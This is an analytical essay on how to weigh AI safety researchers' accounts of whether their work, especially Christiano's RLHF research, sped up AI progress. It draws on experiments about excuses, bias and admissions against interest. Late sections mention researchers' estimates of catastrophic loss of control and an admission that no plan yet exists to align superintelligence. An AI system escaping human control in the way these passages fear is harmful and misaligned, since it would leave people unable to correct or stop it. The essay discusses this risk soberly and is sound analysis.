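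The defence that someone else would have done the work fails if the replacements would mostly have been other safety researchers using the same excuse, because they could have agreed not to do it. How much this objection matters therefore depends on who the replacements would have been, which many researchers don't specify when they assess their own work.

Conjecture concludes that any argument for advancing AI to make it safer needs to be overwhelming. People gain money and prestige from finding such arguments, and any one group can go ahead without the others' consent. If ten groups each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a risky project is worthwhile, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

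A high bar for counterfactual arguments makes sense when a researcher is deciding what to work on next. It doesn't help anyone estimate how much past work sped up AI, because a researcher may have had poor reasons for doing work that turned out to make little difference.

### Experiments on the replacement excuse

Economists call "if I don't do it, someone else will" the replacement excuse when people use it to justify acting selfishly. Andrew Fastow, who went to prison for helping to hide losses at the energy company Enron, said that if he had refused, the company would have found another chief financial officer. He added that this did not excuse what he did.

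Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested how much this reasoning changes behaviour. They gave 124 people, mostly students, a choice between taking €10, in which case the experimenters would have a healthy young mouse gassed, and taking nothing, in which case it would live. 46.0% took the money. Another 128 people made the choice in groups of eight, with eight mice per group, and all eight mice died if even one person took the money. In these groups 58.6% took it, and every mouse died. (Laboratories had bred the mice for research and would otherwise have gassed them all, so the experiment saved some.)

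The difference was only just statistically significant, but a second experiment found a larger one. Participants could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. When they decided alone, 39.7% kept the money. In groups of eight, where the charity received €120 only if all eight gave up their €10, 58.3% kept it. None of the 15 groups made a donation. At least two people in every group had kept the money, so each of them could truthfully say that giving it up would have changed nothing. When the groups learned the result and chose again, the share keeping the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points.

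These people were not necessarily making excuses, because someone who cares only about results and expects others to take the money has a good reason to take it too. Falk and colleagues also found little sign that participants distorted the facts to suit themselves. Participants greatly overestimated the chance that their own choice would be decisive, which weakened the excuse that it made no difference. A separate group of 87 people, who had no choice to justify and were paid for accurate answers, gave similar estimates.

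Other evidence is less reassuring. In a preregistered study, Danzer and Holzmann found that replacement excuses changed people's beliefs about how common selfish behaviour was. Participants in the group experiments also knew from the rules exactly how their choices combined, whereas a researcher has to guess what rivals would have done.

People may use the excuse even for things they think are wrong. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024) set up markets in which each trade cancelled a donation for measles vaccines. In two of the markets, a trader who held back could reduce the number of trades. In a third, any single trader could supply the whole market, so holding back achieved nothing. In that market, 83% of participants tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing, compared with 16% and 32% in the other two. Yet participants rated trading about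 equally inappropriate in all three. When the researchers led some traders to expect more activity from others, those traders also traded more themselves.

People may use the excuse less when a clear social norm condemns the act. The 2017 version of *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* reported that people did not use it when a norm condemned the selfish act, but were more inclined to act selfishly when there was no norm and someone else could do the same thing. The published version (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) says only that the data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse. AI safety has no agreed norm about work that also speeds up AI, so researchers have plenty of room to use the excuse. Carlsmith thought parts of the community were too strict about such work, while Conjecture wants people to be much stricter.

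AI safety researchers have a reason to persuade readers that someone else would have done the same work. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) explain in *If not me, then who?* that people hold someone less responsible when that person could easily have been replaced. A researcher who convinces readers that the work was replaceable can therefore expect less blame.

### Credit and blame

People misjudge their part in joint work even when they have no excuse to make. In 1979 the psychologists Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked 37 married couples how much each spouse contributed to 20 household activities, such as making breakfast. Accurate shares would add up to 100%, but for 16 of the activities the average total was higher. Spouses also overclaimed for some bad things, such as causing arguments. Ross and Sicoly attributed this to people remembering their own contributions more easily than anyone else's.

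Wanting to look good, by contrast, leads people to attribute successes to themselves more readily than failures. In 2004 Amy Mezulis and colleagues combined 266 studies of how people explain good and bad events and found that this difference was nearly one standard deviation on average.

Both biases make people overestimate their part in a success, but they pull in opposite directions when the outcome is a harm. Researchers who remember their own work on RLHF better than their colleagues' may overestimate how much they sped up AI. If they think speeding it up was harmful, they may also want to play down their part. Christiano's guess that he was among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI could be too high because of the first bias, and his guess that he sped it up by a few days could be too low because of the second. We can't tell from research on couples and exam results which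 bias was stronger in his case.

Readers can check for overclaiming by asking each member of a team what share of the work they did and seeing whether the shares add up to more than 100%. This doesn't work for estimates of how many days each person's work sped up AI, because those need not add up to the team's total.

### Changing beliefs after the deed

If cognitive dissonance works as psychologists once thought, it would give researchers another reason to play down the harm, which would arise only after they had acted. In the classic experiment, which Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith published in 1959, students spent an hour on dull tasks such as turning pegs. The experimenters then paid some of them $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. The students later rated how enjoyable the tasks had been on a scale from −5 to 5. The average rating was 1.35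 among those paid $1, −0.05 among those paid $20, and −0.45 among those who had not been asked to tell anyone the tasks were enjoyable.

Festinger and Carlsmith argued that students paid $20 to lie had a good enough reason to do it, while those paid $1 felt better if they came to believe what they had said. On this theory, a researcher who gave up a large salary to do safety work would feel more pressure to believe in it than one who became rich from it. A large shareholding would then be a sign of less dissonance, even though it adds a financial stake.

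Later experimenters usually varied how free people felt to refuse, instead of how much they were paid. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. At most universities, the researchers asked students to write arguments for raising their own tuition fees. They reminded some students that taking part was voluntary and simply told others to begin. Dissonance theory predicts that students who feel free to refuse will move further towards supporting the increase, because they can't blame anyone else for what they wrote.

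This did not happen. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree), support for the increase averaged 2.60 among students with a free choice and 2.66 among those without. The reminder had worked, since students with a free choice rated their freedom to refuse at 6.50 out of 9, compared with 4.44 for the others. The 1983 experiment that Vaidis and colleagues modeled theirs on had found a very large effect, but with only ten students in each condition.

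In the one result that held up, students who had argued for the increase were less opposed to it afterwards than students who had written about a neutral topic. Willem Sleegers told the Association for Psychological Science that this tends to support the core of the theory. But people who have to think of arguments for something may find some of them convincing without feeling any discomfort.

Dissonance theory also survives, but with less evidence behind it. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) agree that their replication did not disprove it. Critics had pointed out that even students who were told to write the essay felt moderately free, so they might have felt dissonance too. Sleegers and colleagues replied that nine earlier studies had reported support for the theory even though their "no choice" groups felt freer still. They also listed about a hundred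 earlier experiments of this kind, most with fewer than 25 people per condition and none with a plan registered in advance.

The replication did not find the expected effect of free choice, so it is risky to argue that a researcher who freely chose to join an AI company must have talked themselves into thinking the work was harmless. There is better evidence that arguing for something makes people favour it more, and researchers at AI companies often have to argue for their work when they give talks or recruit colleagues. The lawsuit experiments also found a large bias among students who had not chosen their side, so the case for expecting bias doesn't depend on dissonance.

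### The symmetry test

One sign of an excuse that readers can check for is that the author applies the counterfactual to the harms of their work but not to its benefits. Suppose a researcher writes that their technique made chatbots safer, and that it hardly sped AI up because a rival would have invented it a year later. The rival would then have made chatbots safer a year later too, so the researcher can claim only one year of extra safety, not the whole benefit.

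Critics also have to be consistent about whether a researcher was replaceable. Someone who blames Christiano for years of acceleration, on the grounds that nobody else would have developed RLHF, must also credit him with years of whatever good it did. Someone who resigns from a laboratory hoping to slow it down can't also say that anyone could have done their old job.

Habryka accused RLHF's defenders of failing this test. In arguments over the previous two years, he recalled, they had said their work mattered because it might well not happen without them, so he thought they could not also say that others would have done it anyway. He was describing several people, and some of them may have made only one of the two claims, but he said he had discussed the question with Christiano as well.

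Christiano replied that he had never thought RLHF would not happen. He thought it was valuable to do it early, so that researchers could start on the next problem, and to steer people towards a cleaner, more flexible method. His team did the work before it was commercially important, and he believed others would have done it once it was.

This is consistent because the benefits and harms can start at different times. Suppose, to simplify, that RLHF was useful for safety research from the start of 2017 but could speed up commercial AI only from the start of 2022, when language models were good enough to sell widely.

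| When others would have developed RLHF (start of year) | Extra years for safety research | Extra years of commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4 | 0 |
| 2022 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 7 | 2 |

If others would have had RLHF by 2022 anyway, Christiano's work gave safety researchers five extra years with it and did not speed up commercial AI. He used the same counterfactual to judge both the benefit and the harm. But if others would have had it two years later than that, his work also sped up commercial AI for those two years. His reply therefore depends on others having RLHF almost as soon as it became commercially valuable.

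The evidence is mixed on whether companies would have developed RLHF themselves just when it began to matter. Christiano had hoped to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018, but Irving's team did not complete one until 2019, partly because it had to build so much of the software itself. A company starting later might have been quicker because it would have had better models and tools, but it might also have been slow to see the value of RLHF. Habryka, who said he might be misremembering, recalled Christiano arguing that RLHF was unlikely to be a commercial bottleneck, because otherwise more people focused on capabilities would have been working on it. If companies could overlook its value for that long, they might not have developed it just when it began to matter.

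Christiano cast doubt on the benefit of his work on RLHF. He wrote that most of the research meant to build on it did not work well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. He had expected interesting results from models about 100 times smaller than the ones needed. So he could have let others develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that worked at a smaller scale. He called this the most compelling argument against the impact of his work.

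His reply therefore answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't show that the work did more good than harm. Some of the extra years for safety research were worth less than he had hoped, and we don't know how long commercial laboratories would have taken without him.

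## Weighing the costs a researcher admits

An admission like Christiano's about the follow-up research on RLHF tends to make readers trust the author more, but it is evidence of candour only to the extent that a biased author would have been less likely than a candid one to make it.

Suppose one researcher writes, "We may have contributed to progress in AI." Another writes, "Our March 2021 paper gave companies the method about a year early, and the critics who said nobody else was close were right." Suppose also that both statements are true. With invented figures, their value as evidence might look like this:

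| Admission | Chance that a candid author makes it | Chance that a biased author makes it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We may have contributed to progress" | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |
| The dated admission, with a size | 40% | 5% | 8 |

Almost anyone who has worked at an AI company could make a vague admission that their work sped up AI, so it barely helps readers tell candid authors from biased ones. Even candid authors often leave out a precise admission, but biased authors do so far more often. A precise admission also helps readers estimate the speedup, because it settles whether a rival would soon have done the same work.

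These ratios can change as authors learn what makes readers trust them. If biased authors notice that precise confessions win trust and start making them 20% of the time, the ratio in the second row falls from 8 to 2.

### Statements against interest in court

American courts normally refuse to treat what someone said outside court as proof that it is true, because nobody can cross-examine the speaker. Rule 804(b)(3) of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* makes an exception when the speaker is unavailable to testify and the statement was so damaging to their own interests at the time that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court reasoned that even people who are not especially honest tend not to incriminate themselves unless they think they are telling the truth.

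An admission against the speaker's own interest is mainly evidence that the speaker believes it. A researcher can sincerely admit to speeding up AI when the work had no such effect, just as a driver can sincerely confess to causing a crash when the brakes failed. But an admission can also be some evidence that the claim is true, because motivated reasoning usually pushes people away from conclusions that hurt them. Someone who reaches such a conclusion anyway may have found the evidence hard to avoid.

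A court treats a statement as against the speaker's interest only if it threatens their money, property or legal claims, or exposes them to liability. Embarrassment alone is not enough. Speeding up AI is legal, so most of what a safety researcher might admit about it would damage only their reputation and would not meet this standard. Readers of blog posts can be less strict than judges, but they should notice how little most of these admissions harm the researcher.

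*Williamson* also limits which parts of a confession count as credible. Police had caught a man driving with cocaine in his car, and he told them that it belonged to Williamson. The Court held that the exception covers only the parts of a confession that incriminate the speaker, and it warned that mixing falsehoods with damaging truths is an effective way to lie. Similarly, a researcher's admission that a project failed gives readers no reason to believe the researcher's further claim that the project didn't speed up AI.

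In criminal cases, a statement that exposes the speaker to prosecution also needs corroboration from other circumstances that clearly show it is trustworthy. Otherwise a friend with little to lose could confess to free the accused. According to an earlier report by the Evidence Rules Committee, corroboration was once required only of defendants who wanted to use someone else's confession. A 2010 amendment, explained in committee notes that Justia reproduces, extended the requirement to prosecutors. Under the current text, judges must also consider any evidence that undermines the statement.

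An AI researcher who says "I sped up AI" can be boasting as well as confessing, so readers should want to see dated papers or messages before believing it.

### Why admissions persuade people

People find a speaker more convincing when the speaker seems to have nothing to gain. In a 1966 study by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, which Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human* describes, a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) found that listeners use what they know about the pressures on a speaker to work out why the speaker is taking a position. As the textbook publisher Lumen Learning explains, they may discount an expert witness paid by one side's lawyers, but they react differently to someone who defends an opinion in front of people known to reject it.

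Trusting researchers more when they defend a view their audience dislikes is sensible, though it can mislead. Christiano defended RLHF on a forum where many readers disagreed with him, which makes him look sincere by this standard, but the defence also served his reputation.

*No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) tested how people react to self-critical scientists. In the study, 337 people read an interview with an invented psychologist, Dr Romberg. He said either that he now doubted one of his old studies because it had weaknesses, or that it had none. He also said he would adopt none, some or many of the reforms then being discussed in psychology, such as publishing his data.

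Admitting weaknesses made Romberg seem more honest and well-meaning, by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a six-point scale, but had no clear effect on how expert he seemed or how credible people expected his future findings to be. Agreeing to reforms had a much larger effect. His credibility was about 2.9 if he refused and between 4.2 and 4.3 if he agreed, and it hardly mattered whether he promised some reforms or many.

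This experiment could not show whether admitting weakness had helped Romberg or denying it had hurt him. So the researchers ran a second one, in which another invented scientist expressed doubts about his old findings, called them definite, or did neither.

| | Called findings definite | Said neither | Expressed doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and goodwill (out of 6) | 4.23 | 4.79 | 5.00 |
| Expertise (out of 6) | 4.56 | 5.10 | 5.14 |
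| Credibility of future research (out of 6) | 3.63 | 4.24 | 4.28 |

Expressing doubts did no better than saying nothing, since the small differences between the last two columns could easily be chance. Claiming certainty did clearly worse, partly because people liked the overconfident scientist less. When Altenmüller and colleagues adjusted for this, only the effect on honesty and goodwill remained. They also describe an earlier study in which a science blogger who admitted an error seemed more honest but less expert. The results may differ because of the kind of fault admitted. Romberg said he had since learned better methods, while the blogger had overstated a result.

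All these studies measure whether people believe a speaker, not whether the speaker is right. Romberg and his study are fictional, so nobody could be right or wrong about them. An author who understands the results can easily gain trust. By writing "I'm sure I made mistakes, and I would do some things differently now", the author avoids sounding overconfident, shows humility and promises reform without admitting anything that anyone could hold against them.

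### How seldom researchers publish their doubts

Real admissions of error are uncommon. The Loss-of-Confidence Project invited psychologists to name one of their own published findings that they no longer believed and to take responsibility for the mistake. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) reports that the project's website had about 4,700 page views and that public comments were overwhelmingly positive. Researchers sent in statements about six studies in the first round, and seven more arrived after a draft of the results appeared online.

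The organisers also surveyed 316 scientists anonymously. 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, and about 12% said it was because of a mistake for which they were mainly responsible. But only 17% of the losses of confidence that they described were on the public record. Those who had kept quiet could give several reasons:

- 68% did not feel sure enough
- 46% thought the finding had attracted too little attention to need a correction
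- 33% worried about hurting their co-authors' feelings
- 24% worried about how others would see it

The organisers recruited respondents through social media and mailing lists for researchers, many of them in psychology, so the percentages may not hold for scientists in general. People who care about correcting errors were probably more likely to answer.

If the 17% is roughly right, readers can infer very little from silence. Suppose researchers with a serious doubt publish it 17% of the time, and researchers without one never publish one. Those with a doubt then stay silent 83% of the time and those without one always do, so silence favours there being no doubt by a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. The ratio may be even closer to 1 for acceleration effects, because the most common reason for silence was not feeling sure enough, and nobody can be sure what would have happened without their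 work.

The 13 statements also show what a useful admission looks like. Christopher Chabris reported in 1992 that chess masters recognise positions better with the right half of the brain. In his statement, he disclosed something readers could not have learned from the article: he and his co-author had tried several rules for excluding unusual results and chosen an uncommon one that supported their hypothesis. Richard Lucas had dropped some participants from a study of extraverts because they seemed to have misread the instructions. He still finds that explanation compelling, but admits he would never have looked for misunderstandings if the results had come out as he wanted. Years later, he had noticed in himself the lopsided search that Kunda describes.

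Rohrer and colleagues argue that an author's doubts deserve some weight even when they add no new facts. Authors usually know a study's weaknesses better than others, and they are probably biased in its favour. If they have lost confidence anyway, the case against the study may be strong.

### Four questions to ask about an admission

Readers can ask four questions to tell a costly admission from a cheap one:

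- Is the cost specific? An author who names a date, a size or a decision can turn out to be wrong. Chabris named the step in the analysis that went wrong, so other researchers know what to distrust.
- Is it the cost that critics press? Someone accused of starting a race between companies gives up little by admitting that the code was untidy.
- Did the author volunteer it before someone else exposed it? Once the facts are public, biased authors have to admit them too, and the likelihood ratio falls towards 1.
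- Did the author change course because of it? Altenmüller's participants rewarded a promise of reform whatever its size, so readers should look for what the author did afterwards.

An admission can be good evidence on one question and poor evidence on another. In another of the 13 cases, Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine had published a finding about women's hormones and make-up. A colleague who was planning to use their public data for a workshop noticed a problem with the statistics. Jones and DeBruine looked into it for a couple of days, agreed, and immediately asked the journal to retract the article. They had not found the error themselves, so the retraction doesn't show that they were unusually critical of their own work. It does show what they do when they are wrong, and they had made their errors easier to find by publishing the data.

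Critics' admissions should be weighed the same way. Habryka volunteered that he had "randomly guessed" how much less AI applications speed up AGI than direct research does, which was the weakest step in his argument. That is good evidence of candour, though he did not widen his range of 8–16 weeks to reflect the uncertainty in that guess.

### Christiano's admissions

In his 2023 post on RLHF and the comments under it, Christiano admitted three things relevant to his own judgment or to the harm done. The later footnote contains a fourth admission.

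| Admission | Specific? | What critics press? | Volunteered? | Changed course? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His early project timelines were about 2.5 times too optimistic | yes | no | yes | no sign of it |
| He expected debate methods to work with models about 100 times too small | yes | partly | yes | no sign of it |
| Safety-minded people's work on training language models is the stronger charge | no | nearly | yes | he had already left OpenAI |
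| He was among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, and sped it up by perhaps a few days | yes | yes | only after criticism | he corrected his earlier wording |

Christiano's admission that projects ran late is the least informative about his candour, because software projects often run late and nobody accuses him of having worked too slowly. Besides the version of RLHF for language models, he had wanted a prototype of amplification by the end of 2018. In amplification, a person uses AI assistants to handle questions that are too hard to answer alone.

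Christiano's admission about his debate forecast is more serious. He had treated RLHF as a first step towards debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them, and towards related methods that break a hard question into easier ones. He had expected these methods to start working with models the size of Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3.

When Habryka argued about the harm done by RLHF, Christiano answered him and, in the same comment, added an argument that the benefit was smaller than he himself had hoped. A biased author would be unlikely to give an opponent a new argument, so this is good evidence that Christiano was trying to be fair. But he did not conclude that the work had been a mistake. In the post he stood by his basic justification for it and remained keen on improving RLHF. He had left OpenAI in 2021 to return to theoretical research,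 but did not give the failed forecast as his reason.

The same admission is a reason to trust his numbers less. Someone who was wrong by a factor of 100 about his own speciality could easily be wrong by a factor of ten about how many days he sped up AI. Forecasting when a method will work differs from estimating a past effect, but he could at least eventually observe whether the forecast was right, which he can't do for the speedup. Readers can reasonably conclude that Christiano is more honest than they had assumed and that "a few days" is less certain.

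Christiano wrote that the big argument for a negative impact was that safety-minded people had helped to train language models, "not the RLHF stuff". He was one of those people, so admitting this went against his interest. But excluding RLHF protected the work he is best known for, which was also the subject of the post. As with the confession in *Williamson*, only the damaging part of the remark deserves extra belief. He also made the charge against a group and gave no dates or amounts.

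In the footnote, he partly makes up for this by counting his own part in early language model training towards his estimate, but he doesn't say how much of the "few days" came from it. If he thinks training language models did more harm than RLHF, his part in that training should account for most of the total. Separate figures would let readers check whether he applied that view to his own work.

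He wrote the footnote in response to readers such as Habryka and Nielsen, whereas he volunteered the failed forecast. But neither critic had uncovered a fact that forced him to rank himself among the top 100, and he could have just restated his original position. The footnote is the only one of the four admissions in which he estimates how much he sped up AI.

### Hubinger's statement

In September 2026, within a day of Coxon's resignation, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that Coxon was right and that people at Anthropic really do believe AI could kill all humans. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on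 track to solve it.

The statement is specific enough to matter because it includes a probability and a time period, and "we do not yet have a plan" is hard to reinterpret later. It is also a concession of what many critics allege, that companies are racing to build something they don't know how to control.

It is less clear whether Hubinger volunteered his statement. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* calls it unprompted, but he was replying to a colleague whose resignation had already drawn enormous attention. A better sign is that he had expressed much the same worry ten months earlier, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). There he judged most current models to be pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. He had adapted that post from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, so he had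 told them before the public.

The Next Web contrasts Hubinger, who did not resign, with Coxon, who decided he could no longer accept the argument that a less careful company would take the lead if Anthropic stopped. Staying doesn't show that Hubinger was insincere, because someone who thinks alignment is unsolved has an obvious reason to keep working on it. A delay to one of Anthropic's models because of the missing plan would be stronger evidence about his sincerity, though he could not order one alone.

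Some critics think such warnings are advertising. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Serazio argues that talk of extinction also promotes the technology as extraordinarily powerful. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour says insiders who talk this way mean that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. He also thinks they distract people from the damage AI is already doing. According to Axios, other critics suspect AI companies of inviting regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors.

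The objection is stronger against some parts of Hubinger's statement than others. A person who wanted to raise Anthropic's value might well say that AI could kill everyone, so that sentence has a likelihood ratio not far above 1. The same person would be less likely to add, about ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, that the company has no plan to prevent it. The remark that Anthropic is trying its best favours his employer, and the admissions around it don't make it more credible.

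Even Hubinger's admission that the plan is missing may have cost Anthropic little in sales, because the plan concerns superintelligence and a business that uses Claude to write software can ignore it. The admission could also help his own team get money and staff, since he leads the research that a company without a plan would need to expand. These are reasons to lower the ratio, but not to 1, because he could have asked for more resources without saying publicly that the problem was unsolved.

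The computer scientist Cal Newport was as hostile to the statement as anyone, but he did not think it was about sales. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he accuses the company's staff of bragging about danger. He argues that the real hazard comes from a narrow kind of AI agent that has hacking tools and runs for days without supervision. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing such agents with almost no effect on their projected revenue, and guesses that they continue because of a quasi-religious belief in superintelligence. If he is right, Hubinger's warning is sincere but mistaken. Newport also welcomed a call to boycott both companies' consumer products, which would be a bad result if the statement were meant as advertising.

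Axios responds to the charge of hype by saying that its reporters had spent months talking with dozens of people inside the companies and found them increasingly frightened. Coxon, who had given up unvested shares to leave, wrote that executives express stronger fears in private than in the press. Huxiu's *多位AI研究人员警告人工智能可能带来灭绝风险* (2026) reports that seven insiders from several companies gave similar warnings within four days. These accounts make a marketing plan less likely. But several of the seven were responding to the same post, and people in this field share friends, forums and former employers, so their agreement is much better evidence that they are sincere than that they are right.

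Christiano published his statement on joining OpenAI's board in the same week. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and said these numbers expressed his beliefs rather than the output of a precise model. Like Hubinger, he was frank about the industry's prospects. But admitting that a whole industry is unprepared is easier than admitting one's own part in that, and he gave no estimate of how much his own work had brought the danger closer.

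Hubinger's admission does matter for judging how bad any acceleration was. If nobody yet has a plan for controlling superintelligence, each day a researcher brings it forward leaves one less day to find one. A safety researcher at Anthropic who accepts his statement can still argue that their own work brought superintelligence only a few days closer, but would find it harder to argue that those days did not matter.

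## Checking the account against predictions, measurements and records

An admission mostly shows whether an author is sincere. Readers can check whether a sincere account is also right only if it makes claims that could turn out to be false. Nobody can observe how much a piece of work sped up AI, but most self-assessments rest on smaller claims about rivals, substitute methods and money, and events can prove many of those wrong.

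Having to bet on a claim makes it expensive to exaggerate. Suppose a researcher privately thinks there is a 60% chance that a rival will match a technique within a year, but tells everyone it is 90%. In a blog post, this costs nothing. At the odds the researcher has stated, a bet means risking $90 to win $10, and by their private estimate they would lose $30 on average:

0.6 × $10 − 0.4 × $90 = −$30

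This deters people who know they are exaggerating, but someone who has convinced themselves of the 90% would happily take the bet. Expecting to find out whether they were right may help such people.

### Expecting to learn the truth

The economist Christoph Drobner tested this with 200 people in Munich in *Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution* (2022). Each person solved 15 puzzles like those in an IQ test, then estimated their chances of having come first, second, third or last in a group of four. Drobner told half of them they would learn their true rank at the end of the session, and the other half they never would. Everyone then found out whether they had beaten one randomly chosen member of their group, and estimated their chances again.

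Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives how much each person's estimate should have changed. The table shows how closely the actual changes followed those amounts, where 1 means one for one and 0 means no relation.

| | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Expected never to learn their rank | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Expected to learn their rank | 0.53 | 0.65 |

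People who expected never to learn their rank took into account how good the good news was but almost completely ignored how bad the bad news was. Those who expected to learn it gave both kinds of news about equal weight.

Drobner also asked participants how much the test mattered for success in studies and jobs. Among people who expected never to learn their rank, those who had received bad news rated the test as less important than those who had received good news did. People who expected to learn their rank showed no clear difference. A researcher who can't deny having sped AI up could similarly decide that the speed-up did little harm.

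The result is weaker than it looks. In *Motivated Beliefs & Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, Batmanov and Grigoryeva (2023) reproduced all of Drobner's numbers but noticed that 87 of the 200 people had given an impossible answer, such as some chance of being last just after learning that they had beaten someone. Without these people, the figures for the group that expected never to learn their rank were 0.74 after good news and 0.44 after bad news. That gap is in the same direction as Drobner's, but with only 59 people left in the group, it could easily be due to chance.

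Earlier research fits Drobner's explanation but doesn't settle whether it is right. He lists 15 studies in psychology and neuroscience in which people estimated their risk of events such as serious illness and could not learn the answer during the experiment. In 14 of them, people responded more to good news than to bad. Eight studies in economics, most of them about test scores, had mixed results, and in the only one where people were told they would learn the truth, they leaned towards pessimism. But the two fields also used different methods, which may account for the difference.

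Researchers who estimate how much their own work sped up AI are like the participants in Drobner's experiment who would never learn their rank. Drobner compared only an immediate answer with no answer, so his experiment doesn't show whether expecting an answer in ten years would help. Researchers would probably judge more carefully if events could refute their claims within months than if they expected an answer only in the distant future.

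Even when people learn honestly from feedback, memory can later undo what they learned. Zimmermann (2020), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, gave people feedback on how they had done in an IQ test. Good feedback had a lasting effect on their beliefs about themselves, while bad feedback had an effect at first that then faded. People also recalled the two kinds of feedback differently. Paying them for accurate beliefs reduced the bias.

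An AI researcher might therefore take a worrying sign seriously when it appears, such as a sales team's excitement about a safety technique, but barely remember it when writing a self-assessment five years later. Nobody can pay the researcher for accuracy, because the right answer is unknown.

### Having to justify a judgment

Public criticism may not keep researchers honest. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research showing that having to justify a judgment can reduce bias, make no difference or make bias worse. They concluded that it works best when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose views they don't know.

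Few real audiences are like this. The psychologist Philip Tetlock told Beck (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. For accountability to help, he added, people must respect the audience and must not feel pressure to defend what they have already said or done. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, gave a similar warning about American intelligence agencies, which faced demands for accountability after failing to predict the attacks of 11 September 2001.

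An experiment by Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), reported in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, shows most clearly that timing matters. They asked 325 people about four political issues, including the death penalty. Some expected to justify their opinions to another participant, and others believed their answers were anonymous. Half wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and half afterwards. Coders scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7, where 1 meant seeing only one side and 3 meant recognising at least two.

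| | No audience | Audience with unknown views | Liberal audience | Conservative audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts written before taking a position | 1.56 | 2.05 | 1.66 | 1.76 |
| Thoughts written after taking a position | 1.64 | 1.39 | 1.32 | 1.47 |

Facing an audience whose views they did not know made people think in more complex ways if they had not yet taken a position, and in simpler ways if they had. People who knew the audience's views and had not taken a position moved towards those views. The scores measure only how complex people's thinking was, and a person can give a balanced account of an issue and still be wrong.

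Accountability can also make people more modest. In *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement* (2002), Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues asked 77 students to write a page on whether the United States should explore Mars and then grade their own essays. Students who expected to defend their grades to an expert in logic and composition gave themselves 6.31 out of 9 on average, compared with 6.82 for students whose grades were anonymous. The difference was barely statistically significant. The researchers did not establish what grades the essays deserved, so the lower grades may not have been more accurate.

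Christiano wrote his 2023 post under nearly the opposite of the conditions that Lerner and Tetlock recommend. He had first written in favour of the approach in 2015, had worked on it for years and knew that many of his readers disagreed with him. The 1989 experiment suggests that people in this position mostly look for reasons why they were right. But Christiano did change his mind on one point in the comments, after Habryka explained how broadly he was counting AI investment.

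A laboratory could get a better check by asking new researchers to write down, before they start work, how much they expect to speed up AI. It would also tell them that an outside panel will question them in three years about how much they did. The panelists would have to keep their own views to themselves.

### Turning an account into claims that can fail

Readers who have only the finished account can still rewrite its main claims so that evidence could count against them.

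| What the researcher claims | A version that could be wrong | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Others would soon have done it | A laboratory with no ties to the researcher was already building it before the result became public | Rivals' papers, code and job advertisements from before that date |
| A simpler method would have worked nearly as well | With the same model and budget, users prefer the simpler method's answers at least 45% of the time | Side-by-side tests |
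| The money would have come anyway | Investors were already negotiating before the product appeared | Dated deals, board papers and news reports |

The third claim is often the easiest to check. In October 2022, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were in advanced talks about more funding. OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until 30 November, so the release can't have started the negotiations, although people commonly credit it with the multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI that Microsoft announced in January 2023. It may have made the deal larger or faster. Google's reaction looks more like a consequence of the release, because the *New York Times* reported in December 2022 that the company's managers had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. An estimate of ChatGPT's effect is therefore probably too high if it includes both companies' spending, and probably too low if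 it includes neither.

When analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months, faster than any earlier consumer app, Habryka wrote that he had raised his estimate of its impact by 50% because he had not expected anything so extreme. Because he gave a number, readers can judge whether the news justified the change. It probably justified a smaller one, since the user count shows how popular ChatGPT was, but not whether investors would have spent the same money a few months later because of GPT-4.

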